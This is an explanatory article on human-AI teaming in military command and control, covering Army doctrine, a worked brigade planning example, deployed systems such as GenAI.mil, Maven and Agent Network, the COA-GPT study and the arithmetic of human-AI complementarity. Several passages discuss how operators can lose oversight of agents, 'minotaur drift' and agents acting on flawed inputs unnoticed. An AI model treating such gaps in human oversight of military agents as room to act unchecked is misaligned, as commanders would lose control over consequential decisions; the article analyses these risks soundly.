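# Human-AI Teaming in Military Command and Control: What People Contribute When Language Models Share the Reasoning

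## Command and control and the tasks given to language models

Human-AI teaming in military command and control means dividing staff work and decisions between officers and AI systems. Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over forces, together with the staff work, information and procedures that support it. The AI systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text, plans or computer code in response to instructions. Armed forces use them in headquarters and operations centres to summarise intelligence, draft plans and compare options. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States.

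The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its basic manual on the subject, assigns command and control (C2) to "a properly designated commander", because in Army doctrine command belongs to a person rather than a headquarters. A system of people, processes, networks and command posts supports the commander, and people are its most important part. For some years the Army used "mission command" as a name for nearly all of this, which confused its officers. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* describes the return to the older term, "command and control".

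### The art of command and the science of control

The 2019 manual distinguishes command from control. Command is a commander's lawful authority over subordinates. The manual describes it as more art than science because it "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Control is the regulation of forces so that they act in line with the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how it should end. Control is closer to science because a staff can measure much of what it involves, including movement rates, supply consumption, weapons effects, and the time a unit needs to start and finish a task. In 2012 the U.S. Army still formally defined the art of command as "the creative and skillful exercise of authority through timely decisionmaking and leadership". The 2019 edition dropped both "art of command" and "science of control" as defined terms but kept the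 contrast in the text.

The doctrine gives only weak support to a division of labour in which the machine takes control and the officer keeps command. Control needs some art too, because a commander has to judge how able subordinates are and how much will go wrong. A great deal of staff work is also neither measuring nor commanding. The 2012 manual describes three steps: processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding. A database handles the early steps, but a language model can write a paragraph about what the enemy probably wants, which belongs to a much later step. It therefore helps to sort staff work under three labels instead of two: calculation, interpretation and acts of authority.

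### One plan, from receipt to revision

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades at 18:00 to seize a bridge 60 kilometres away by 06:00 the next morning. The example is invented, but it follows the steps of the Army's military decision-making process.

When a brigade receives a mission, its staff calculates how much time it has to plan. A common rule lets a headquarters use a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the units that have to carry out the order. The staff must first subtract the time needed to move. Suppose the mission arrives at 18:00 and the whole brigade has to be at a bridge by 06:00. Its 400 vehicles, spaced 50 metres apart, form a column 20 kilometres long. At 20 kilometres an hour, the first vehicle reaches the bridge in three hours and the last an hour later, so the column must start at 02:00. That leaves eight hours for planning and preparation, so the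 headquarters should issue its order by 20:40, rather than the 22:00 it would get by taking a third of the full twelve hours.

Arithmetic can't settle whether the whole brigade has to be there at 06:00 or only enough of it to take the bridge. Mission analysis, the next step, is mostly interpretation of this kind. The staff reads the division's order to identify tasks it implies but doesn't state, such as keeping the road open for fuel trucks, and to understand the purpose of the tasks it does state. A collapsed bridge is a failure if the division wants to use it for its own tanks, but may be good enough if the purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing.

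The staff then drafts courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for achieving the mission that the commander will compare before choosing one. The brigade might drive straight down the main road, take a longer track through the forest, or fly infantry in ahead of the vehicles. Thinking up these options is interpretation, while checking that the helicopters can lift enough soldiers is calculation. The staff tests each COA in a war game, in which an officer plays the enemy and responds to every move. Estimates of fuel and losses can come from tables, but an officer or a model has to choose the enemy's moves, and the quality of the war game depends on how good those choices are.

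Comparing the options takes judgement as well as arithmetic. Suppose the staff scores the road 5 for speed and 2 for surprise, and the track 2 for speed and 4 for surprise. The road wins by 7 to 6, but if the commander counts surprise double, the track wins by 10 to 9. Choosing the weights means judging how much speed or surprise this operation can give up. Anyone who receives a ranked list of options, whether from an officer or a machine, should ask about the weights first.

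The 2012 manual calls this sequence analytic decision making. The staff generate several options, compare them against criteria and choose the best. This is slow, and a change in conditions can force them to start again. In intuitive decision making, an experienced commander recognises the kind of situation and goes more or less directly to a plan. The Army advises blending the two. A model that drafts and scores options in minutes makes the analytic approach much faster, at least in principle, and that is probably a large part of its appeal to a staff with a deadline of 20:40.

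Then the commander decides. A language model could easily have produced the same decision, which may be only four words long, but it binds nobody until a person with lawful authority adopts it. The staff turns the decision into a written order. A model can draft the order quickly, but the order is bad if it lists the tasks and loses their purpose. When the commander approves the order, that is again an act of authority.

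The plan has to change during the operation, for example because a scout finds the road blocked or the guard on the bridge is twice the expected size. Under mission command, the U.S. Army's current name for its approach to C2, battalion commanders may alter their part of the plan without waiting for permission, so long as they serve the commander's intent. In air operations, battle managers match aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during the operation and make comparable changes at short notice. Adjusting a plan requires calculation, interpretation and authority in very little time. Commanders can delegate the authority to make these changes, but Army doctrine states categorically that they cannot delegate responsibility for them.

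### Models, agents and where the person stands

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text so far, adds that piece, and repeats. Further training makes the continuation useful, so that a request for a summary or a plan produces one. The same procedure produces both correct and invented sentences, and they read alike. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* gives a small example. An AI tool wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and the person building the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic.

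Language models' abilities are also uneven, in ways that experience with human subordinates does not prepare an officer for. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) reviewed task results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

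An agent is a model with tools, a memory, and a loop that keeps it working through a chain of steps towards a goal. The brigade's intelligence officer can paste a report into a plain model and get an answer about it. If the officer asks an agent to watch the bridge, the agent picks the databases, runs the searches, keeps notes and raises an alert when something changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from the agent, and the agent from the deployed system, which includes the operators and the organisation around them.

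These additions create new problems. An agent's output at each step becomes input to the next, so an early misreading can affect later steps. An agent with memory changes from week to week, even if nobody alters it. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating systems and identified eight assumptions behind them. Agents weaken all eight, including the assumptions that behaviour is repeatable and that testers can specify the inputs. The researchers also argue that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight, because the operator may no longer have an accurate picture of what the agents are doing.

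How much control a person has is a separate matter from what the software can do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists three ways of using language models in C2: chatbots that advise, semi-autonomous systems that suggest COAs but cannot execute commands, and agents with the authority to act. The first two keep a person in the loop for the final decision, while the third leaves the person on the loop at best. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe particular actions more than whole systems, and a person can be in the loop for one of a system's actions and on the loop for another.

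### What is in use

GenAI.mil has the most users. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, launched this portal for commercial models in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini. Within two months it had more than a million users, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In its first six months it had over 1.6 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents, according to a later department statement.

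It is less clear how many of these people use it regularly. In June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, on one and a half million people "using AI every day". Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that a deputy undersecretary, James Mazol, gave different figures at a conference in September. Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Michael's figure was therefore almost certainly a count of everyone who had ever tried it. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count that is inconsistent with Mazol's total because it is higher. Half a million regular users is the safer figure, though it is an official's estimate. It is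 also weak evidence of use in command, since the department introduced the portal for back-office work and other general tasks. Mazol did say, however, that frontier models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks as well.

The Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir, combines sensor data and helps commands detect threats, develop targets and coordinate operations. In May 2024 a five-year contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 Maven had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That month the department's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven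 is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to every command in the service (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

It is hard to tell how many of those users work with a language model. In his survey of US contracts, Drinkall had to infer LLM use from the 2024 Maven award, though it was explicit in other entries. In November 2024, Scale AI released a defence version of Meta's Llama model for generating courses of action, and Anthropic's Claude became available on a classified cloud. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI won contracts to develop agentic systems.

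Thunderforge is meant for the planning process itself. The Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for adopting commercial technology, awarded the contract in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The plan was for a prototype that takes in operational data, drafts plans and orders, and runs automated war games of COAs, with the Indo-Pacific and European Commands as its first users. In the bridge problem, those tasks would cover nearly every step between receiving the mission and making the decision.

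Agent Network followed on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War announced it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promising agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners, and the project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from a newer firm, Lumbra. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The department answers that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

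As described, that puts a person in the loop for the strike. Before that decision, the agents sort through the reports and turn some findings into options, and at the promised speed nobody can approve each step. The commander is therefore on the loop at most for this earlier work, and chooses among the options it produces.

A month later the Army declared its Next Generation Command and Control ready to scale across the force. It replaces separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace with shared data, and lets every level from the individual soldier to the corps run AI applications, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). There is less public evidence from other countries. Drinkall mentions British trials of LLM-based training platforms and intelligence tools, and notes that China has made AI in military planning a national priority.

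### Two questions

A staff and a model achieve complementarity when they do better together than either would alone. Suppose the brigade staff plans the attack on the bridge better with a model than without one. If the model alone would have produced an even better plan, the officers' changes made it worse, and the team falls short of complementarity despite the staff's improvement. To test for complementarity, an experimenter has to measure the staff alone, the model alone and the two together on the same problem.

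The other question is who is responsible for the result. Under Army doctrine, the commander alone is responsible for what the command does or fails to do. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents as a hobby, also concludes that commanders must own every authority and every risk, because an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for a position when ordered into it. But a rule can make the brigade commander responsible for the attack without giving her the time or the knowledge to judge her options, and the standard of meaningful human control requires both. If she could not have known that the model had misread the guard on the bridge, it is not obvious that she, or anyone else, is to blame for what followed.

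## How officers and models divide the reasoning

An officer and a language model can share a planning problem in at least four ways. The model can draft options for the officer to choose from, or criticise a plan the officer has drafted. It can turn the officer's words into inputs for a solver or simulator, which does the calculating. The officer can also set the intent and some limits and leave an agent to do the work. The choice matters because a mistake that is easy to see under one arrangement can be nearly invisible under another.

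Suppose the brigade has taken its bridge, but a counter-attack has cut off one company on a hill across the river. The company's water will run out at midnight on Tuesday, and the brigade wants to deliver enough for two more days. The company has 120 soldiers on paper. At 6 litres each per day, they need 1,440 litres for two days, which weigh 1,440 kilograms without containers. A helicopter can lift 1,500 kilograms, so one flight is enough. Trucks could take a forest track past an enemy post, and cargo drones, which carry 40 kilograms each, would need 36 flights.

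However, 40 soldiers from another unit have retreated onto the same hill. The company reported this by radio, and the report is in the brigade's log but not in its orders. The 160 people now on the hill need 1,920 litres, which takes two helicopter flights. If only 1,440 litres arrive, the water runs out at noon on Thursday, twelve hours early.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Who can notice an error | Where an error enters unseen |
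|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, officer selects | Mission, map, forces, doctrine | Several COAs | The officer comparing them | In a fact that all the drafts share, or an option the model never drafts |
| Officer drafts, model criticises | The officer's plan, plus any data the model can read | A list of objections | The model, then the officer who judges its objections | In an assumption the officer never wrote down |
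| Model translates, solver computes | A problem in plain language | A computed answer and an explanation | The solver, if an input is impossible; the officer, if the inputs are on display | In the translation into numbers, or in the explanation |
| Officer sets limits, agent executes | Intent, limits, access to tools | Completed actions and a log | A supervisor who reads the log | In any step that breaks no limit |

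### The model drafts and the officer selects

The logistics officer gives a model the brigade's order, the map and a list of units, and asks for three ways to get water to the hill. The model drafts one plan using the helicopter, one using the trucks and one using the drones. The officer weighs speed against risk and picks the helicopter. All three drafts take the number of soldiers, 120, from the order, so comparing them can't reveal that the number is wrong. The officer would have to check it against the radio log, which is the kind of work the drafts were meant to save.

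In *COA-GPT*, an early research system, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory used this arrangement to plan a river crossing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo draft plans for a task force that had to cross by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

The model first receives standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant, with short excerpts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre and on offensive and defensive tasks, and a template for its answer. It may order each unit either to move to a point and attack whatever it meets or to engage a particular enemy unit. It then receives a one-sentence mission, a paragraph on the terrain with the names and coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and exact position. In some runs, the researchers also supplied a map image, using a version of GPT-4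 that accepts pictures.

Within seconds, the model returns a named plan with a short description of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. Software draws the orders as arrows on a map. The commander then comments in plain text, and the model rewrites the plan. Goecks and Waytowich scripted two rounds of comments so that every plan received the same feedback. In the first round, the commander asked for both aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation. In the second, the commander asked the model to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. The simulation ran only after the commander had approved the final plan, so the commander commented without seeing how any version performed.

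The test took place in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units faced 17 enemy units controlled by the game's built-in AI. Nearly all the enemy units held fixed positions near the crossings and fired at anything that came within range. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

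The COA-GPT study compared its results with those of earlier reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error, and those of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The strongest of the earlier systems had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With no such training and no comments from the commander, the text-only version of COA-GPT still beat all of these systems on average. Without comments, the version with the map image only matched them. Comments raised the scores and made them less variable, and the best version scored 3.4% below the human expert.

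COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other systems or the expert. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each of its units received a single order at the start, while the expert and the earlier systems could react throughout the battle. The overall score is quite impressive given that handicap, but the scoring rules also helped. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy and is then lost still earns a net 10 points, and the published rules award no points for taking the objective. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against this kind of measure. He cites the body counts of the Vietnam War, when units inflated enemy losses to please their superiors and the totals were a poor measure of the enemy's determination to fight on.

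The experiment can't show whether a commander and a model achieve complementarity. The comments were scripted and sound, so it tested whether the model could follow good advice, not whether a commander under pressure would think of any. The expert also never played with one order per unit, which would have made the comparison fair.

The sample plan that the researchers put into the standing instructions also contains a small error. The entry for an aviation unit includes an order addressed to an infantry unit's identification number. The error may have done no harm, but a commander looking at arrows on a map would not have seen it.

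Later models have long since superseded the two that Goecks and Waytowich used, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current system would achieve. The system has changed too. In July 2026 the Army took it to Project Convergence, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, as a testbed with interchangeable components. Leaders can now convey their intent to agents by drawing on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory promises planning in seconds instead of hours or days, but its announcement includes no test results.

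### One model or a chain of them

COA-GPT goes from the mission text to the orders in one step. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean paper published in April 2026, proposes splitting the same work among several programs that follow the steps of military planning. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the stated and implied tasks. A simple rule-based program marks out the battlefield. Other models combine terrain, enemy doctrine and recent sightings into a picture of the enemy, with solid lines for observed units and dashed lines for units whose positions the software has inferred. A war-gaming model then tests friendly plans against the most likely enemy plan and recommends one, with reasons. The commander makes the final decision.

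The main advantage of the Korean design is that the staff could check the list of tasks before any software plans from it. A commander who dislikes a COA-GPT plan can't easily tell whether the model misread the mission or the map. In the Korean design, a line might give the strength of the company on the hill as 120, and somebody could correct it if it was wrong.

A chain also carries early errors forward, so Park and colleagues want the most precision in mission analysis. They are less careful about the war game. They suggest that the model planning for the friendly side could also plan for the enemy, if it has learned the enemy's doctrine. But if that model overlooked a ford across the river, neither side would use the ford in the war game, and the recommended plan would look safer than it is.

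Their claim that current AI can generate every possible course of action is also too strong. In the StarCraft scenario, sending 16 units over four bridges allows 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, assignments, even without considering timing. Any system has to leave out nearly all of them, and the officer never sees which ones were left out. The Korean team has not yet tested its design, so the case for it rests only on the design's structure.

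### The officer drafts and the model criticises

Here the logistics officer plans the helicopter flight and asks a model to find faults. If the model is given only the plan, it can check that 120 times 6 times 2 is 1,440 and that the load is under 1,500 kilograms, but it will find nothing wrong. If it is also given the radio log, it may well find the extra 40 soldiers. A critic is therefore most useful when it has information that the planner did not use.

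Thunderforge, the planning project for the Indo-Pacific and European Commands, uses AI agents to critique plans for different military domains in parallel and flag weaknesses that planners may have missed, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. There is little public evidence on how good the criticism is. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that teams using agentic AI finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The claim appeared in coverage of an e-book from Scale AI, a Thunderforge contractor, so the figure is best treated as the company's own, although the coverage credits the test to an unnamed research organisation.

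An officer who drafts first has already thought about the problem before seeing the model's answer, which reduces the risk of anchoring. The disadvantage is that the officer also defines the problem. In July 2025, strategists on a course at the U.S. Army War College wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. They left out Taiwan, and Donovan, a Scale AI system, never mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, conclude that language models can't reason towards something that is absent from their inputs and has no precedent. Taiwan is a strange example of this, because it comes up constantly in writing about conflict between the United States and China, so the model almost certainly had precedents. Perhaps nobody asked it what the papers had omitted. Still, the incident suggests that a model critiquing a plan may accept the plan's boundaries.

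When an officer asks a model for weaknesses, it will also nearly always list some. If it raises ten objections and each takes three minutes to check, the officer needs half an hour to check them all and find the one about the 40 soldiers. An officer in a hurry may stop after the fourth and could miss it.

### The model translates and a solver computes

A deterministic program returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. In the third arrangement such a program does the calculation, while the language model turns the officer's request into inputs and explains the answer. The officer types that the company needs two days of water with as few flights as possible. If *S* is the number of soldiers and *n* the number of flights, the model might write:

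minimise *n*, subject to 1,500 × *n* ≥ 6 × 2 × *S*

With *S* = 120 the solver returns one flight, and with *S* = 160 it returns two. Both answers are correct for their inputs. The error is the model's setting *S* to 120, which is easy to miss because everything that follows is precise. The model's explanation can also be wrong. It might write that one flight "will keep the company supplied until midnight on Thursday", although the solver computed only a weight and did not account for weather or enemy fire.

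Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has built a war-gaming tool, GenWar, on this principle. Setting up a scenario in AFSIM, a detailed military simulator, can take a team of specialists a month or more. GenWar adds a chatbot that converts a commander's plain-English description of a scenario into AFSIM inputs within minutes. The model may invent things, but the simulator rejects inputs that make no sense, such as landing aircraft on the moon, as APL's staff explained in Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025). A physics-based simulator is good at catching that kind of error, but it can't catch a believable wrong number, such as a company strength of 120.

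The most developed argument for relying on deterministic tools comes from the Army War College, in *Neocentaur* (Barry and Wilcox, 2025), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. It builds on two established images, the centaur, in which a person directs the machine, and the minotaur, in which the machine directs the person. Barry and Wilcox fear "minotaur drift", in which tired staffs gradually hand over decisions they were supposed to supervise. Their neocentaur pairs people with hybrid AI, which combines a generative model with symbolic AI (programs that apply explicit rules).

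The right mix depends on the level of war. Barry and Wilcox see the greatest risk at division and corps, where headquarters have to respond quickly to the fighting and still think creatively about what comes next. They would give fires and intelligence staffs deterministic tools for target and terrain analysis, and would probably keep purely generative course-of-action tools away from planning and supply teams. In one of their examples, which is similar to the water problem, a talented planner takes several hours to work out the time, fuel and ammunition an infantry brigade needs to move from an airfield to its battle positions. They say hybrid AI could do this in seconds, but a purely probabilistic system can't be fully trusted with the figures.

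In a week-long classified war game in May 2025, the AI system Donovan gave rough estimates of movement times instead of calculating them. It also lacked geospatial reasoning and needed careful management to retain information from earlier rounds. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) also reports that the programme paying for the licences could not fund improvements, so the faults remained.

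These are mostly complaints about missing tools, and current models can use tools. An agent that can run code and call a route planner doesn't need to guess a movement time, and one with a database can look up what happened in an earlier round. Wilcox and Metcalf concede that the technology has already moved on, though they think the cognitive and moral problems remain. The remaining computational objection is narrower, that an agent usually decides for itself whether to use a calculator and might not use one. A headquarters could require every weight, time and fuel figure in an order to include a record of its calculation and inputs. That record would also show "*S* = 120" to someone who might have read the radio log.

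For supply problems, an officer mainly needs a known method and inputs that somebody can check. Determinism is not quite the right requirement, because a program that always enters 120 soldiers is deterministic even when that number is wrong. A simulator that draws the weather at random may give the commander a much better idea of whether the helicopter will get through, although it is not deterministic.

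Barry and Wilcox also argue that generative models suppress novel ideas, citing Barry's "bounded novelty theorem" without setting out a proof. Even if they are right, a deterministic solver is no better at producing novel ideas, because it searches only the options that someone has encoded. If nobody lists the river as a route, it will never propose boats. Their worry about officers losing practice also applies to solvers, perhaps more strongly, because an exact answer is harder to dispute than a paragraph of prose.

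The article says that rigorous testing by experienced Army wargamers has validated Barry's own deterministic system, but gives no figures. Two Army wargamers also tried the system on The Convergence, an Army podcast. Neither provides much evidence that it works. The War College makes a strong case for giving models proper tools, but its case for keeping models away from planners even when they have those tools is weak.

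### The officer sets limits and an agent executes

The logistics officer now writes an instruction to keep the company supplied with water until midnight on Thursday, use at most two helicopter flights, and stay away from the town. An agent looks up how many soldiers the company has, calculates the load, books a helicopter and sends the loading order. If it searches the radio log, it finds the extra soldiers, books a second flight, which its limits allow, and does better than the officer who picked one of three drafts.

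If the agent relies on the personnel database instead, it bases each later step on 120 people. The pallets, fuel and flight plan are all consistent. One flight is within the limit of two, so nothing triggers an alarm, and the first person to notice the error may be a soldier on the hill on Thursday morning. The officer limited what the agent could do but didn't specify what it had to know first. Requiring a radio call to the company to confirm the number of people before loading would probably have prevented the error.

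The Army is also introducing agents for administrative and cyber work. The software company Salesforce said that the Defense Department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its autonomous agents for missions involving sensitive information, according to *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026). *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* (TechRadar, August 2026) reports that Army agents also do specialised cyber work under supervision, while commanders decide which operational risks machines may handle. When commanders set those permissions, they decide many future cases at once. An administrative agent's mistake can often be corrected the next day, but a failure to deliver water is harder to put right.

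### The Army laboratory's future staff

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a headquarters staff that would move among several arrangements. The proposed software would generate, analyse and compare plans continuously as new information arrived. Some soldiers would check incoming data, others would question the software about the risks to supplies or intelligence, and others would adjust the plans. They might make these adjustments by speaking, sketching, moving units in a virtual sandbox, or highlighting part of a plan and saying "fix that".

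The paper describes an imagined future narrated by invented soldiers, so it offers no evidence that any of this works. But it makes a good argument that a staff could lose useful habits. Officers repeat instructions, restate concepts and discuss ideas in groups partly because this gives everyone the same understanding of the plan. McDowell and colleagues think attempts to introduce new technology often replace these habits. In the brigade, for example, a dull meeting about water may be where the radio operator mentions the 40 extra soldiers.

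A companion paper, *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, lists what researchers would have to solve first. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) point out that most methods for learning from human feedback use one person's comments, or treat several people's comments as though they came from one person. But staff officers often disagree. For example, the supply officer may want two flights to the hill while the air officer, worried about missiles, wants one. The paper proposes reusable "team design patterns", templates that assign each part of a task to a person or a machine and let either shift work when the other reaches its limits.

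McDowell and colleagues also expect dispersed commanders who lose contact to be able to predict one another's choices if they run the same planning software. But in their own story, a distant battalion is unlikely to have the best plan among its options because its sensors can't detect what the others can, and a captain has to get a message through the jamming. The company on the hill would have the same problem if its radio had failed before it reported the new arrivals. Its software would count 160 people and predict two helicopters, while the brigade's would count 120 and send one.

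## When a team can outperform its best member

An officer can do better with a model's help and still do worse than the model would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. With the AI's advice they reached 69%, but they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On a different task, identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%.

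Only the bird result shows complementarity, because the team outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. Researchers use the term "augmentation" when a team outperforms the human alone, whether or not it outperforms the AI.

Armed forces also have good reason to care about augmentation, because a commander has to make the decision however well the model scores. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. The model's own score is still worth knowing, because a headquarters can use it to work out how much accuracy its officers add or remove when they change the model's answers.

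### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose an engineer officer and a model both judge whether each of 100 bridges can carry a tank. The officer gets 70 right and the model gets 80 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the officer is as likely to be right about a bridge the model gets wrong as about any other. Then both get 56 bridges right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), only the model gets 24 right, only the officer gets 14 right, and both get 6 wrong.

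Where they agree, the team keeps the shared answer, so it gets the 56 right and the 6 wrong. The other 38 bridges determine whether the team is any good. Let *a* be the chance that the team follows the model when only the model is right, and *b* the chance that it follows the officer when only the officer is right. Then:

team accuracy = P(both right) + *a* × P(only the model right) + *b* × P(only the human right)

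team accuracy = 0.56 + 0.24*a* + 0.14*b*

A team that always picks the right member has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 94%, the highest possible score. An officer who accepts every answer from the model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and scores 80%, the same as the model alone. A team that settles each disagreement by tossing a coin scores 75%.

To beat the model, the officer must overrule it correctly more often than he overrules it wrongly. If *a* is 0.8, he wrongly overrules it on about 4.8 of the 24 bridges where only the model is right. He must therefore correctly overrule it on more than 4.8 of the 14 bridges where only he is right, so *b* must exceed about 0.34.

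Overruling the model often is not enough. If an officer overrules it equally often whether it is right or wrong, then *b* = 1 − *a* and his team's accuracy is 0.70 + 0.10*a*, which cannot exceed 80%. To exceed 80% in this example, he has to overrule the model more than 1.7 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right (24 ÷ 14).

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule for a team that always keeps an answer on which both members agree. Such a team outperforms both members exactly when siding with the human against the model corrects more errors than it introduces, and siding with the model against the human does too. Each member's accuracy matters only through its effect on those disagreements.

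### What the officer needs

Independent errors are a generous assumption. If the officer and the model both rely on the same outdated survey, they will tend to be wrong about the same bridges. If their scores stay at 70 and 80 but both are wrong about 15 bridges instead of 6, then both are right about 65, only the model is right about 15, and only the officer is right about 5. The ceiling falls from 94% to 85%. With *a* still at 0.8, *b* must now exceed 0.6 for the team to outperform the model.

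Team members usually make different errors because they have different information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes a model's value on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to what a particular person already knows. If a better model has improved only on matters an officer had already mastered, its marginal value hardly changes. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) mentions other possible sources of complementarity, including different objectives and models of the world.

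The officer also needs a way to tell whether he or the model is right. The date of the model's survey could help. If a flood damaged several bridges after that date, he knows to doubt the model's answers about those bridges. Without such a clue, he might know that the model is wrong about 20 bridges but not which ones. Even experts find this hard. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes simulated chess teams that paired a program trained to imitate human players with a much stronger engine. The weaker partner had better moves in some positions, but a chess expert could identify only a small part of these advantages.

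Finally, the gap in skill can't be too large. When one member is far better, that member is right in most disagreements, so the weaker member's corrections help only if they are very selective.

Campagner and colleagues collected counts from seven medical studies that can be used to calculate real values of *a* and *b*. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. In a study of knee scans, radiologists were right 76% of the time at first, the AI 80%, and the final diagnoses 77%. At least one of the two was right in about 95% of cases, so the radiologists missed most of the possible gain. When only the AI was right, they followed it in 46 of 284 cases, so *a* was about 0.16. When only they were right, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases, so *b* was about 0.91. In these disagreements, they overruled the AI almost as often when it was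 right (84%) as when it was wrong (91%), which is close to ignoring it.

The final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' initial diagnoses and the AI's in only three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians were initially at least as accurate as the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit this explanation well. In all four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in most of the cases where only the AI was right, which looks more like overriding the AI too often than too rarely.

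The counts also show a limit of the formula. In one of the three successes, a study of bowel lesions, clinicians gave the right final diagnosis in 245 of the 1,371 cases that both they and the AI had got wrong, perhaps just because they took a second look. When a problem has more than two possible answers, a team can also settle on one that neither member proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes. Staff work often has no correct answer to check against. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, observe that people often have to judge an agent's output by whether it is useful or acceptable rather than correct. The formula therefore works less well for a plan to attack a bridge than for a calculation of the bridge's strength.

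### The average result

The experimental evidence on complementarity comes mainly from medicine, classrooms and online platforms, not from military headquarters. For their 2024 review, the usual starting point, Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, all published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for the human, the AI and the team. These papers covered 106 experiments and gave 370 comparisons. The researchers put the comparisons on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

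On average, the teams did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23), so the experiments showed augmentation without complementarity. The results varied so much that the average is a poor prediction for any one system.

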